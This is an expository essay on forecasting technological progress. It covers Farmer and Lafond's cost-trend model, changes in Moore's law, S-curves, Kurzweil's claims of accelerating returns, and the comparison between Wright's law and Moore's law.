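Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this. They suggested that faster progress may require riskier investments or amplify every fluctuation.

This relation makes the costs of fast technologies harder to predict, but it has much less effect on predictions of dates. A technology that improves at 0.50 a year would typically have a K of 0.40, equal to about ten months of progress. One that improves at 0.10 would have a K of about 0.10, equal to a year of progress. Transistors are much steadier than the fit predicts, with a K equal to about six months of progress, so judging trends in general by Moore's law makes them look more reliable than they are. Solar modules are less steady than the fit predicts, with typical shocks equal to a year and a half of progress.

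### The solar forecast since 2013

Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar module prices. Starting from the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt, they predicted that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, and they gave a roughly 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

They also showed how to turn such a forecast into the odds that solar modules will be cheaper than a competitor in a given year. If the competitor costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and its price never changes, solar's price has to fall threefold to match it. That takes about 11 years at the average rate, so solar has an even chance of being cheaper in 2024. The same formula gives it only a 10% chance in 2018, and still only about 72% in 2030.

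In Gapminder's figures, the price fell by 64% between 2013 and 2021, compared with a median forecast of 55%, so it reached its 2021 level about two years earlier than forecast. The error is a third of the standard error for an eight-year forecast. But the forecast is hard to refute because its range is so wide. Starting from Gapminder's 2013 price of $0.73, the 95% range for 2021 ran from about $0.10 to $1.14, so even a large price rise would have fallen within it.

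The comparison depends on which market's prices are used. The series in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources, including Farmer and Lafond's own data for 2004–2009 and, from 2010, a benchmark for modules sold in Europe. Tariffs make panels more expensive in the United States, where PV Tech, a trade publication, put the price at just over $0.28 a watt in the three months to November 2025. The median forecast for 2025 was about $0.25 in 2013 dollars. Since 2013, American prices in general have risen by far more than the 13% difference between these two figures, so even American buyers were paying less than forecast.

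Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation of solar production in the same paper was much less successful. World solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and they calculated that at this rate it would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. They warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Eight years of growth at 42.5% would have multiplied solar output by 17, but Gapminder's figures show that capacity rose only about sixfold between 2013 and 2021. The doubling time had lengthened from two years to three, while the price of panels fell a little faster than before.

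Some researchers still forecast energy costs by assuming a constant yearly rate of decline. *Will national renewable costs continue declining* (2026) does this partly because it is simple, and forecasts based on cumulative production (Wright's law) have been about as accurate. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) relied mainly on Wright's law in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. They compared future energy systems using probabilistic cost forecasts and concluded that a rapid switch to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars.

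### Rates of performance

Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues measured progress by performance rather than cost. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) choose a measure that reflects what buyers want from a technology, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, and plot its logarithm against time. The slope of the best-fitting line is the improvement rate, k.

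Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, found that a constant exponential rate of improvement was a good fit for all 28 technologies they studied. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, give rates for those 28 and two more. Doubling times ranged from about 13 months for optical telecommunication (an annual rate, k, of 0.651) to 58 years for hybrid corn (k = 0.012), with a median of a little under five years. Performance doubled in 22 years for electric motors, 12 for combustion engines and 10 for batteries.

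Five of the technologies closely match ones that Farmer and Lafond studied:

| Technology | Cost halved every | Performance doubled every | Performance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 6.9 years | 7.3 years | Watts per dollar |
| Memory chips | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | Transistors per chip |
| Hard disks | 1.2 years | 2.2 years | Data per unit of volume |
| Wind turbines | 17 years | 7.5 years | Watts per dollar |
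| DNA sequencing | 10 months | 2.4 years | Base pairs per dollar |

The two solar figures agree, which is reassuring because the teams used partly different years and methods. The hard-disk figures differ because makers can reduce the cost of storing data without packing it more tightly. For wind, Farmer and Lafond used turbines in Denmark, so the country and period may explain the gap. Period almost certainly matters for DNA sequencing, because the performance data run from 1970 to 2004, while the cost data begin in 2001 and include a point a few years later when costs suddenly began falling faster.

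A close fit to a straight line doesn't show that shocks are temporary or that the next ten years will follow the line. Triulzi and Magee report that a straight line explains between 73% of the variation (for superconductors) and 99% (for fuel cells and cameras). But a random walk with drift also fits a line closely if the technology improves a great deal, because the total improvement is so much larger than the fluctuations. The rates also come only from record-breaking results, so the series can never go down. The series are short too, with 398 data points across the 30 technologies and only five, over 26 years, for fuel cells.

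Most technologies have no performance record. The 30 domains account for only about a tenth of the 5.3 million American patents that Triulzi and Magee analysed. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to fill the gap by dividing the whole US patent system into 1,757 technologies and inferring each one's rate of improvement from its patents. This approach has some support, since Benson and Magee had found a correlation of 0.76 between how fast a technology improves and how many citations its patents attract within three years.

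The think tank ITIF (2020) reports that estimated rates of improvement range from 1.9% a year for skin-treatment devices such as hair removers to 288.8% for some network software. More than 60% of the technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year, so their performance takes more than five years to double. If these estimates are roughly right, the rapid doubling seen in computing is unusual.

A patent-based estimate of how fast a single technology improves could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Triulzi and Magee list these estimates beside the measured rates for their 30 technologies, and nine are at least twice or at most half the measured rate. For electronic computation, the measured rate is 0.33 and the estimate is 1.02, which would shorten the doubling time from about two years to eight months.

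### Which technologies the test leaves out

Farmer and Lafond chose their data mainly by what was available. People are more likely to keep and publish a long price record for a product that sold well than for one that failed, so the sample probably contains too many successes.

Farmer and Lafond made the sample more favourable still by dropping 13 technologies, which they chose using each technology's whole record, including the years to be forecast. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known that nuclear electricity would become more expensive while solar panels became cheaper. The hindcasts therefore show how well a constant rate works for technologies that kept improving, but a forecaster also has to allow for the chance that a new technology will not keep improving.

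The sample is also weighted towards chemicals. Farmer and Lafond put 39 of the 53 technologies in that group, which includes metals such as aluminium, and only four are computer or electronic hardware. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972. Long records also produce far more hindcasts than short ones. The record for American milk covers 79 years, and the lengths of the series imply that it accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 hindcasts, or a fifth. Only nine technologies have enough data for a hindcast 20 years ahead, and milk supplies 54 of the 121 hindcasts made that far ahead.

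Farmer and Lafond checked for some of these problems. Giving every technology equal weight made no important difference, and neither did removing a random half of them, repeated 10,000 times, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual series. These checks can't correct a bias that affects all the series, such as the bias from including only technologies successful enough for someone to have kept records.

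The model also has no separate term for abrupt changes in the rate of progress. The sample contains several such changes, so the measured errors include their effects. But these errors are averages over many technologies, so they may understate the risk for a technology whose rate is about to change.

Cost is also an incomplete measure of what a technology can do. Farmer and Lafond did not adjust for quality, so a television with a far better picture at the same cost counts as no progress. Cleaner and safer power stations can count as a step backwards because they cost more to build.

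### From a steady rate to a date

Even when a trend holds steady on average, the dates predicted from it are often wrong. Fye and Mullins counted a ten-year prediction as correct if it was off by no more than three years. With correlated shocks, forecasts would meet that standard about 80% of the time for transistor costs but only about a third of the time for solar prices. Mullins found that 49% of real forecasts based on measured trends met it. Many missed dates are therefore compatible with trends that are constant on average.

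The formula is most useful for predicting the cost, up to about 20 years ahead, of a technology that has been getting cheaper for decades. At the past average rate, the cost of a transistor would take about 14 years to fall a thousandfold, with a standard error of nearly 3 years. A forecaster can use that range to plan a purchase of computers, but not to predict when computers will be able to drive a taxi.

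Using the formula for much longer periods is riskier because it assumes that the average rate stays the same, and the main hindcasts stopped at 20 years. Under that assumption, a forecast of transistor costs 30 years ahead has a standard error of just under 5 years, which is smaller in proportion to the lead time than the error of a ten-year forecast. Over longer spans, however, the rate can speed up or slow down. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) re-examined six long series on computing and communication that earlier researchers had treated as exponential, and found that the doubling time had shortened in every one. Farmer and Lafond accept that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of about 50 years or less.

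## Technologies whose doubling times changed

Moore's law, the best-known doubling time in technology, has changed since it was first published. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years, and it did. People have since used "Moore's law" for several other quantities, and growth in some of those has slowed much more.

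### Why Moore changed his rate

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) predicted how many components a chip would need for the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely. The number that minimized cost was about 50 in 1965, and Moore expected it to be 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

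Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, looked at where the growth had come from. Sixteen yearly doublings since 1959 made a 65,000-fold increase, which he split into three parts:

| Source of the increase, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 |
| Better design of circuits and devices ("cleverness") | 100 | 6.6 |

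Moore saw no reason for chips to stop getting larger or their circuit lines to stop getting finer. But the best memory chips had so little empty space left that better design could at most quadruple the number of components per chip. Larger chips and finer lines had together produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years, and Moore predicted a doubling roughly every two years by the end of the decade. The Computer History Museum's *1965* adds that his newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memories, so part of the change in doubling time came from counting a different mix of chips.

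The two-year doubling time has lasted for decades. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor had 208 billion in 2024, an average of one doubling every two years. Blackwell is two chips joined together, but counting only one barely changes the result.

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found that the number of transistors per unit of area rose in six waves between 1959 and 2013. In each wave, density grew at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly at all for at least three. Tenfold growth in six years is a doubling time of 1.8 years, but the same growth spread over the full nine years is a doubling time of 2.7 years. A forecaster who measured only the fast years would have expected later increases in density too early.

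### One name for several quantities

"I never said 18 months," Moore told an interviewer in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, referring to the doubling time many people quote as Moore's law. According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, the figure came from David House, an Intel executive, who was talking about chip performance. House reasoned that chips would have more transistors and that each would also be faster, so performance would double sooner than the transistor count.

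House's 18-month doubling time for performance held for a long time. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) found in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* that the performance of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009. Forecasters go wrong when they apply one quantity's doubling time to another. Over twenty years, doubling every year gives a millionfold improvement, compared with ten-thousandfold for every 18 months and a thousandfold for every two years.

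As Halfhill complained in Microprocessor Report in 2004, Moore and others had changed the definition of Moore's law over the years to fit the data better. Such changes make the law hard to refute, because someone can nearly always find a quantity that is still doubling.

The quantities moved together for decades because of Dennard scaling, a set of design rules that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published in 1974. A transistor that switches f times a second uses power of roughly

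P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) and V is the voltage. Suppose engineers make every dimension of the transistor 1.4 times smaller and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance also falls by 1.4, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times faster. Its power then falls by half, and since twice as many transistors fit in the same area, the chip runs no hotter. Twice the transistors at 1.4 times the speed gives 2.8 times the computing. If each such step takes two years, performance doubles every 16 months, close to House's figure.

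The scaling ended when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current even when they are switched off. With the voltage fixed, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so doubling the number of transistors doubles the heat from the same area. Transistor counts kept growing, but chipmakers stopped raising the clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes each second) and put several slower processors on each chip instead. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Lila Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser, dates the end of exponential growth in clock speed to 2004.

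| Quantity | Earlier doubling or halving time | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | 1 year (1959–1975) | About 2 years |
| Capacity of a memory chip (DRAM) | 1.5 years, for two decades | 2 years from 1998, then 4 years (2006–2010) |
| Clock speed | Steady exponential growth | None since 2004 |
| Computations per unit of energy | About 1.6 years (1946–2009) | 2.6 years after 2000 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.4 years | Roughly flat since the early 2010s |

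The periods in the energy row overlap because Koomey and colleagues first fitted one rate to all their data, from the vacuum-tube machine ENIAC in 1946 to the computers of 2009. Within that period, however, efficiency doubled every 1.35 years in the vacuum-tube era, faster during the switch to transistors, and more slowly afterward. Koomey later re-examined the years after 2000 in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time, now out* and found a doubling time of 2.6 years, a slowdown he attributed to the end of Dennard scaling. At that rate, efficiency improves 14-fold in ten years, compared with 83-fold at the rate first fitted to all the data.

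Results for supercomputers are similar. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient machine performed 4.5 billion operations a second per watt in late 2013 and 65.4 billion in 2023, a doubling time of about 2.5 years. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, put the doubling time of efficiency at 2.29 years for 2008–2023, while performance doubled every 1.85 years. Growth in supercomputer performance had slowed from 2008. The studies that *Green HPC* (2024) reviews disagree about why. One points to slower growth in the number of components, and another to the end of Dennard scaling.

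Cost per transistor, the quantity closest to Moore's original subject, has changed most. It stopped falling with the 28-nanometre generation, which entered mass production in the early 2010s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, finds that it is now rising at the newest generations from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TechInsights' *Moore's Law broken?* points out that each transistor must cost more if general inflation adds 8.2% to costs over two years and density improves by only 7%. These are analysts' estimates, since chipmakers keep their real costs private.

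The break is far outside the range that a constant rate allows. At the average rate that Farmer and Lafond measured for transistors, the forecast would have been for cost to fall 148-fold in ten years. Given the typical shocks they measured, no fall is nearly six standard errors from that forecast, or about four if bad years tend to follow one another. Their data are for prices rather than manufacturing costs, but that difference is unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

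### Disks, genomes, medicines and reactors

The price of hard disk storage per gigabyte had fallen exponentially at a steady rate for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, and Rieber and Muehlhauser found that they stayed comparatively flat afterwards. Some storage companies had set their prices expecting disk prices to return quickly to the old trend, and they were wrong. The storage company Backblaze paid about 11 cents a gigabyte in 2009 and 1.4 cents in 2022, a halving time of about four and a half years. The floods can't explain all of this slowdown, because the factories had reopened long before 2022.

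The cost of DNA sequencing changed its rate twice, as the records of the US National Human Genome Research Institute show.

| Period | Cost of sequencing a human genome | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 to $525 | 2.7 years |

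The sudden fall began when sequencing centres switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. A forecaster who assumed in 2011 that the cost would keep halving every five months would have predicted that a genome would cost about a hundredth of a cent in 2022. Farmer and Lafond's ten-month halving time averages fast and slow years and doesn't describe any of the three periods.

Some technologies become less cost-effective over time. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named the trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Over the same period, chemists had learned to make hundreds of times more compounds a year and DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster, but these better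 tools did not make new drugs cheaper to develop. One of Scannell's explanations is that every new medicine has to improve on the good, cheap ones already on sale. In 2020 Scannell and other colleagues reported that the decline had stopped around 2010.

The cost of building American nuclear reactors fell at first and then rose. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016), who traced construction costs in seven countries, found that American costs climbed from roughly $600–900 per kilowatt for reactors begun in 1967 to $1,800–2,500 for those begun in 1972, in 2010 dollars and excluding interest. Over that period, costs doubled about every three years. South Korea's costs fell over the following decades, so the physics of reactors did not make the rise inevitable. A forecaster would have had to predict how each country would regulate and organise its construction.

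### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

Moore could see a slowdown coming because he knew how much empty space was left on a chip. The trend line alone would not have told him, because a logistic curve is almost exponential at first. Its growth rate at any moment is

growth rate = k × (1 − N/L)

where N is the present level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. While N is small compared with L, growth hardly slows.

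If the doubling time starts at two years, growing from 0.1% of the ceiling to 10% takes 13.6 years, and the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart during that period. Reaching half the ceiling takes another 6.3 years. A forecaster who has watched steady growth for more than a decade may therefore have only a few years left before it slows sharply.

Fitting an S-curve to the early data doesn't solve the problem, because the ceiling hardly affects that part of the curve. Two curves whose ceilings differ by a factor of ten look almost the same while both are low, but in this case they would flatten about seven years apart. The forecaster has to get the ceiling from another source, such as physics. The physicist Richard Feynman estimated in 1985 that computers could in principle become 10¹¹ times more energy-efficient. Koomey and colleagues calculated that efficiency had since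 improved 40,000-fold, which left about 21 doublings. Those would take 33 years at a doubling time of 1.57 years, or 55 years at 2.6 years.

When a technology reaches its ceiling, another with a higher ceiling can replace it. *The real cost of sequencing* (2016) describes the long exponential trends in computing as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each innovation. If the replacements arrive at regular intervals and each brings a similar improvement, the overall trend looks exponential. Growth stalls if they come late, as it did between the waves that Burg and Ausubel found, and accelerates if they come faster or bring larger gains.

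### Evidence of acceleration

The economist William Nordhaus (2007) estimated that computing performance had improved over two centuries by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure, starting from clerks doing sums by hand. Most of the gain came after a break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. A forecast that extended the pre-war rate would have badly underestimated later performance.

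Nagy and colleagues tested for acceleration more formally in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They measured the amount of data people could store, the amount they could send and the speed of calculation, each in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of these six series began in the nineteenth century. Their main model allows the doubling time to shorten by the same amount every year. For example, a doubling time of three years in 1950 that shortened by 0.04 years annually would reach one year in 2000 and zero in 2025, when performance would become infinite.

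No real technology can do that, so such a trend has to break down before its final date. Nagy and colleagues also tried two less extreme forms of acceleration: a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and two straight lines with one break. They could reject a constant doubling time for all six measures, but they couldn't tell which form of acceleration was right. The curves are almost the same over the period with data but diverge widely afterwards, so they are nearly useless for predicting dates.

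Another reason not to extend these trends is that Nagy and colleagues took their data from a collection published in 2006, which covers very little of the period after clock speeds stopped rising. The evidence for acceleration up to about 2000 is strong, but it doesn't show that acceleration continued.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that technological progress in general accelerates, because people use each generation of technology to build the next and better tools lead to faster progress. Kurzweil adds that success attracts more money, which raises the growth rate itself. He plotted 49 calculating machines and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

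He also applied the idea to progress as a whole, claiming that its overall rate doubles every decade. From this he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The sum behind that figure counts each decade at the rate reached by its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

The first decade counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240. These figures apply the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Using the starting rates instead gives a total of 10,230 years, and letting the rate rise smoothly gives about 14,800. The same method explains another of Kurzweil's figures, that a century of progress would take 25 years. With a smooth rise, it would take 30.

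The arithmetic is about a third too high, but that matters much less than what a "year of progress" means. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* points out that if progress has always doubled every ten years, people made as much of it between 1992 and 2002 as in all of history before 1992. The same holds for anything that doubles at a constant rate. *What Next?*, a 1999 lecture by the computer scientist Jim Gray, makes this observation about computer storage, where it is believable, but it isn't believable for farming, medicine and printing taken together. Kurzweil can reply that the doubling used to take longer, so earlier centuries contributed more than this calculation implies. Even so, he estimated that the twentieth century achieved only 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and if the rate doubled every decade, more than a quarter of that would have come in the 1990s.

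Kurzweil accepts that every particular technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one takes over when the old one approaches its limit. Computing had already gone from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. He predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 but that computing would keep growing.

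Computing kept growing through four such changes, which is evidence for his answer. But a historian who starts with a technology that kept improving will find that a replacement always came along. Clock speed has not resumed its earlier growth in more than twenty years, and the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending fell for six decades despite new methods.

Computing hasn't kept accelerating as Kurzweil expected either. The formula he fitted has a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2025. It predicts 2.5 billion calculations a second for $1,000 in 2000 and about 5 × 10¹⁶ in 2025. In 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card for $1,999, a little over $1,000 in 2001 dollars, rated at about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on very low-precision numbers. On this generous comparison, the doubling time has averaged 1.2 years since 2000, so it has not shortened.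 In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the card performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which puts the average doubling time at 1.6 years.

### Choosing events, measures and curves

Kurzweil argued that progress as a whole is accelerating by using lists of milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and noting that the gaps between them shrink. The result depends on which events are included. People remember more of what happened recently, so a list may well include ten inventions from the past century and ten from the thousand years before it. The gaps would then shrink towards the present even if inventors had worked at a constant rate.

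The physicist Theodore Modis, who supplied some of the milestones that Kurzweil used, drew the opposite conclusion from similar data. In a 2002 paper he collected thirteen lists of turning points since the Big Bang and assumed that every turning point was equally important, so that a shorter gap meant faster change. He found that an S-shaped logistic curve fitted better than an exponential and that the rate of change had already peaked. His forecast of a slowdown is no more reliable than Kurzweil's forecast of a speed-up, since it rests on the same kind of list. His argument that the data alone don't rule out an S-curve is stronger.

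The choice of measure matters just as much. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, counted about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided them by the world's population. In 2005 he reported that innovation per person had peaked in 1873 and fallen back to about seven a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. But the world's population grew from about 550 million in 1600 to 6.5 billion in 2005, so the same rate per person means about 4 innovations a year in 1600 and 45 in 2005. Huebner's figures therefore suggest that people have become less inventive since 1873, but that technology was changing about eleven times as fast in 2005 as in 1600. Historians may also need decades to recognise which inventions were important, which would make the count for recent years too low.

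Luu objects to how Kurzweil fits his curves. Luu looked at a chart of computer hardware that combined many points from the silicon era with a single much older one. The old point pulled down the early end of the fitted curve, which made the other end bend upwards. Kurzweil read this bend as lasting acceleration. Luu recalls that chip engineers at the time expected the fast growth to be temporary and Dennard scaling to end soon, and that undergraduates learned this in class. He also accuses Kurzweil of rounding up. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual annual rise at 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

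This objection is the most damaging because it concerns information Kurzweil could have used at the time. It applies less to Nagy and colleagues, who used longer data series and still found acceleration.

### How to test for a change of rate

Some arguments about changing rates come from imprecise language. When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed that computing had grown exponentially, Kurzweil answered by comparing a machine he had used in 1967, which cost millions of dollars, with a far faster one he had just bought for $2,000. Rieber and Muehlhauser note that Tuomi had never denied such progress and was using "exponential" in its strict sense. Comparing two machines gives an average doubling time but can't show whether the doubling time was constant, because an exponential curve can be drawn through any two rising points.

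A simple test compares the average yearly change before and after a suspected break. If the yearly shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

K × √(1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of yearly changes before and after. For solar panels, with a K of 0.15 and ten years on each side, the standard error is 0.067. Their cost fell by about 0.10 a year on the logarithmic scale, so even if progress stopped completely for ten years, the difference would be only 1.5 standard errors, too small to rule out bad luck. The same complete stop in transistor costs would be 4.7 standard errors. If good and bad years come in runs, both results are weaker still.

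The test's usual threshold of about two standard errors is fair only if the forecaster picked the date of the break before looking at the data. Someone who tries every possible date and keeps the one with the strongest result will often seem to find a break in a series that never had one, so the threshold then has to rise to about three. Nagy and colleagues let a computer choose the break dates to avoid human bias, but a computer search also makes a break easier to find, so their evidence for two straight lines may be a little weaker than their test implies.

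A model with a break will also always fit at least as well as one without, since it has more numbers to adjust. Nagy and colleagues therefore used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra number:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of data points) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

The likelihood measures how probable the data are if the model is right, and the test selects the model with the lowest score. A break adds two parameters (its date and the new slope), which raises the penalty by about 6.8 points when there are 30 data points. Nagy and colleagues warned that even a model that passes this test may forecast badly, because a trend that has broken once can break again.

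New data are better than any formula for testing whether a doubling time has changed. Koomey and colleagues fitted a single rate to data from 1946 to 2009 and expected the historical pace to continue. The last nine years had little effect on a line covering 63 years. Koomey later found a slowdown after 2000 in the same data, but he already knew that Dennard scaling had ended when he chose to examine those years. The chipmaker AMD then gave him figures for 2008 to 2016, most of which he could not have used in the original analysis. They lay almost exactly on the slower trend.

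## Why some trends stay exponential: production and research effort

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping that pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. A constant doubling time can therefore depend on steady growth in something else, such as production or research, and may lengthen if that growth slows.

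### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, reported that aeroplanes became cheaper to build as manufacturers built more of them. The relationship he found is now known as Wright's law:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Cumulative production is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first one, and b measures how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the percentage saved per doubling, called the learning rate, is

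learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that b is 0.38 for solar modules. Since 2^(−0.38) is 0.77, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 23%. If a module costs $1 when manufacturers have made a million of them, it will cost 77 cents at two million, 59 cents at four million and 45 cents at eight million.

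### Two laws with the same forecast

Wright's law has no dates in it. A forecaster who wants one must also predict how fast production will grow. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out what follows if that growth is exponential. Suppose cumulative production starts at Q0 and grows at a continuous rate g, so that after t years it is Q0 × e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = a × Q0^(−b) × e^(−bgt)

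Everything before the last factor is constant, so the cost falls exponentially at a rate of b × g a year. This is Moore's law in its general sense, and the cost halves every ln 2 / (b × g) years. As long as production grows at a constant rate, cost data can't show which of the two laws is right.

Lafond and colleagues measured b, g and the fall in cost separately. Some of their results, converted into learning rates and doubling times, show how closely Sahal's formula fits:

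| Technology | Learning rate | Cumulative production doubled every | b × g | Measured yearly fall in log cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | 1.2 years | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 38% | 1.1 years | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Solar modules | 23% | 2.2 years | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Wind turbines | 5% | 1.9 years | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Primary aluminium | 13% | 7.5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Neoprene rubber | 63% | 46 years | 0.02 | 0.02 |

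The neoprene row shows why it is risky to take learning rates literally. Rubber makers probably didn't learn more from each doubling of cumulative production than chipmakers did. Neoprene got about 2% cheaper each year while cumulative production hardly grew, so the formula fits only with a very large b. The cost may have fallen for reasons unrelated to production.

### If production growth halves

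The two laws give different forecasts once production growth changes. Under Moore's law, the cost trend stays the same. Under Wright's law, halving the production growth rate g doubles the time costs take to halve, which for solar modules would rise from 5.7 years to 11.5.

The change would take years to complete, because cumulative production includes everything made in the past. The table shows the cost of solar modules under Wright's law, as a percentage of the starting cost.

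| Annual production from now on | Cost after 10 years | Cost after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every 2.2 years | 30% | 9% |
| Doubles every 4.4 years | 44% | 23% |
| Stays at today's level | 58% | 47% |

In the last case, the first halving of cost takes about 16 years and the second takes another century, because each halving requires a sixfold increase in cumulative production. A forecaster using Moore's law would predict the figures in the first row whatever happened to production.

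Solar power has since provided a small test of the two laws. Capacity grew more slowly after 2013, rising sixfold by 2021. With a b of 0.38, that rise implies a 49% fall in module prices. Farmer and Lafond's time-based forecast was a 55% fall, and prices actually fell 64%, so the forecast that accounted for slower production was less accurate. Both errors are well within the normal range, so this one case can't show which law is better.

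### Which law forecasts better?

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to compare six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law came close behind. The gap between them was largest in long-range forecasts, where it was borderline statistically significant. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law.

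A third formula, in which cost depends on annual production, did worse than the others over short periods but not dramatically worse overall. Nagy and colleagues concluded that both experience and large factories lower costs. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

Lafond and colleagues tested 51 technologies, mostly from the same database, with the random-walk model Farmer and Lafond had used. Wright's law was again only slightly better than Moore's, and when one law's forecast had a large error, the other's usually had a similar one. For solar modules, the typical yearly shock was 0.145 under Wright's law and 0.153 under Moore's. For hard disks, Wright's law did worse, at 0.364 compared with 0.314.

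Even this small advantage is partly artificial, because both studies tested Wright's law using the true production figures for the forecast years. Someone making a real forecast has to guess those figures. Lafond and colleagues mention a 2008 study by Alberth that found Wright's law vastly superior, but their own results are much closer to those of Nagy and colleagues.

The tests are close because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Cumulative production is even smoother, since one bad year hardly changes a total built up over decades. A formula derived by Lafond and colleagues implies that if production grows by 10% a year, the random swings in the growth of cumulative production are only about a fifth as large as the swings in production itself. To tell the laws apart, researchers need products whose output grew unevenly or collapsed, and neither database has many.

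### Does making more cause the cost to fall?

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the usual argument that increased production causes costs to fall. Firms gain experience as they produce more and use it to improve the technology, which lowers its cost. If this is right, a government can make a technology cheaper by paying people to buy it early.

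But falling costs could also cause production to rise, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose a product's cost falls by 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production. Each 1% cut in price raises sales by 2%, and rising incomes add another 10% a year, so sales grow by 30% a year. A researcher who fitted Wright's law to these figures would find a b of 0.10/0.30, or 0.33, and a learning rate of 21%, close to the roughly 20% that early studies often found. In this example, though, subsidising production would not reduce the cost.

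Lafond and colleagues list research, economies of scale and the prices of materials among the other factors that may also drive both trends. They cite work suggesting that firms do more research when they expect to sell more, in which case production would lower costs mainly by encouraging research. They also cite researchers who found large improvements in technologies that hardly anyone was producing yet, which learning from production can't explain.

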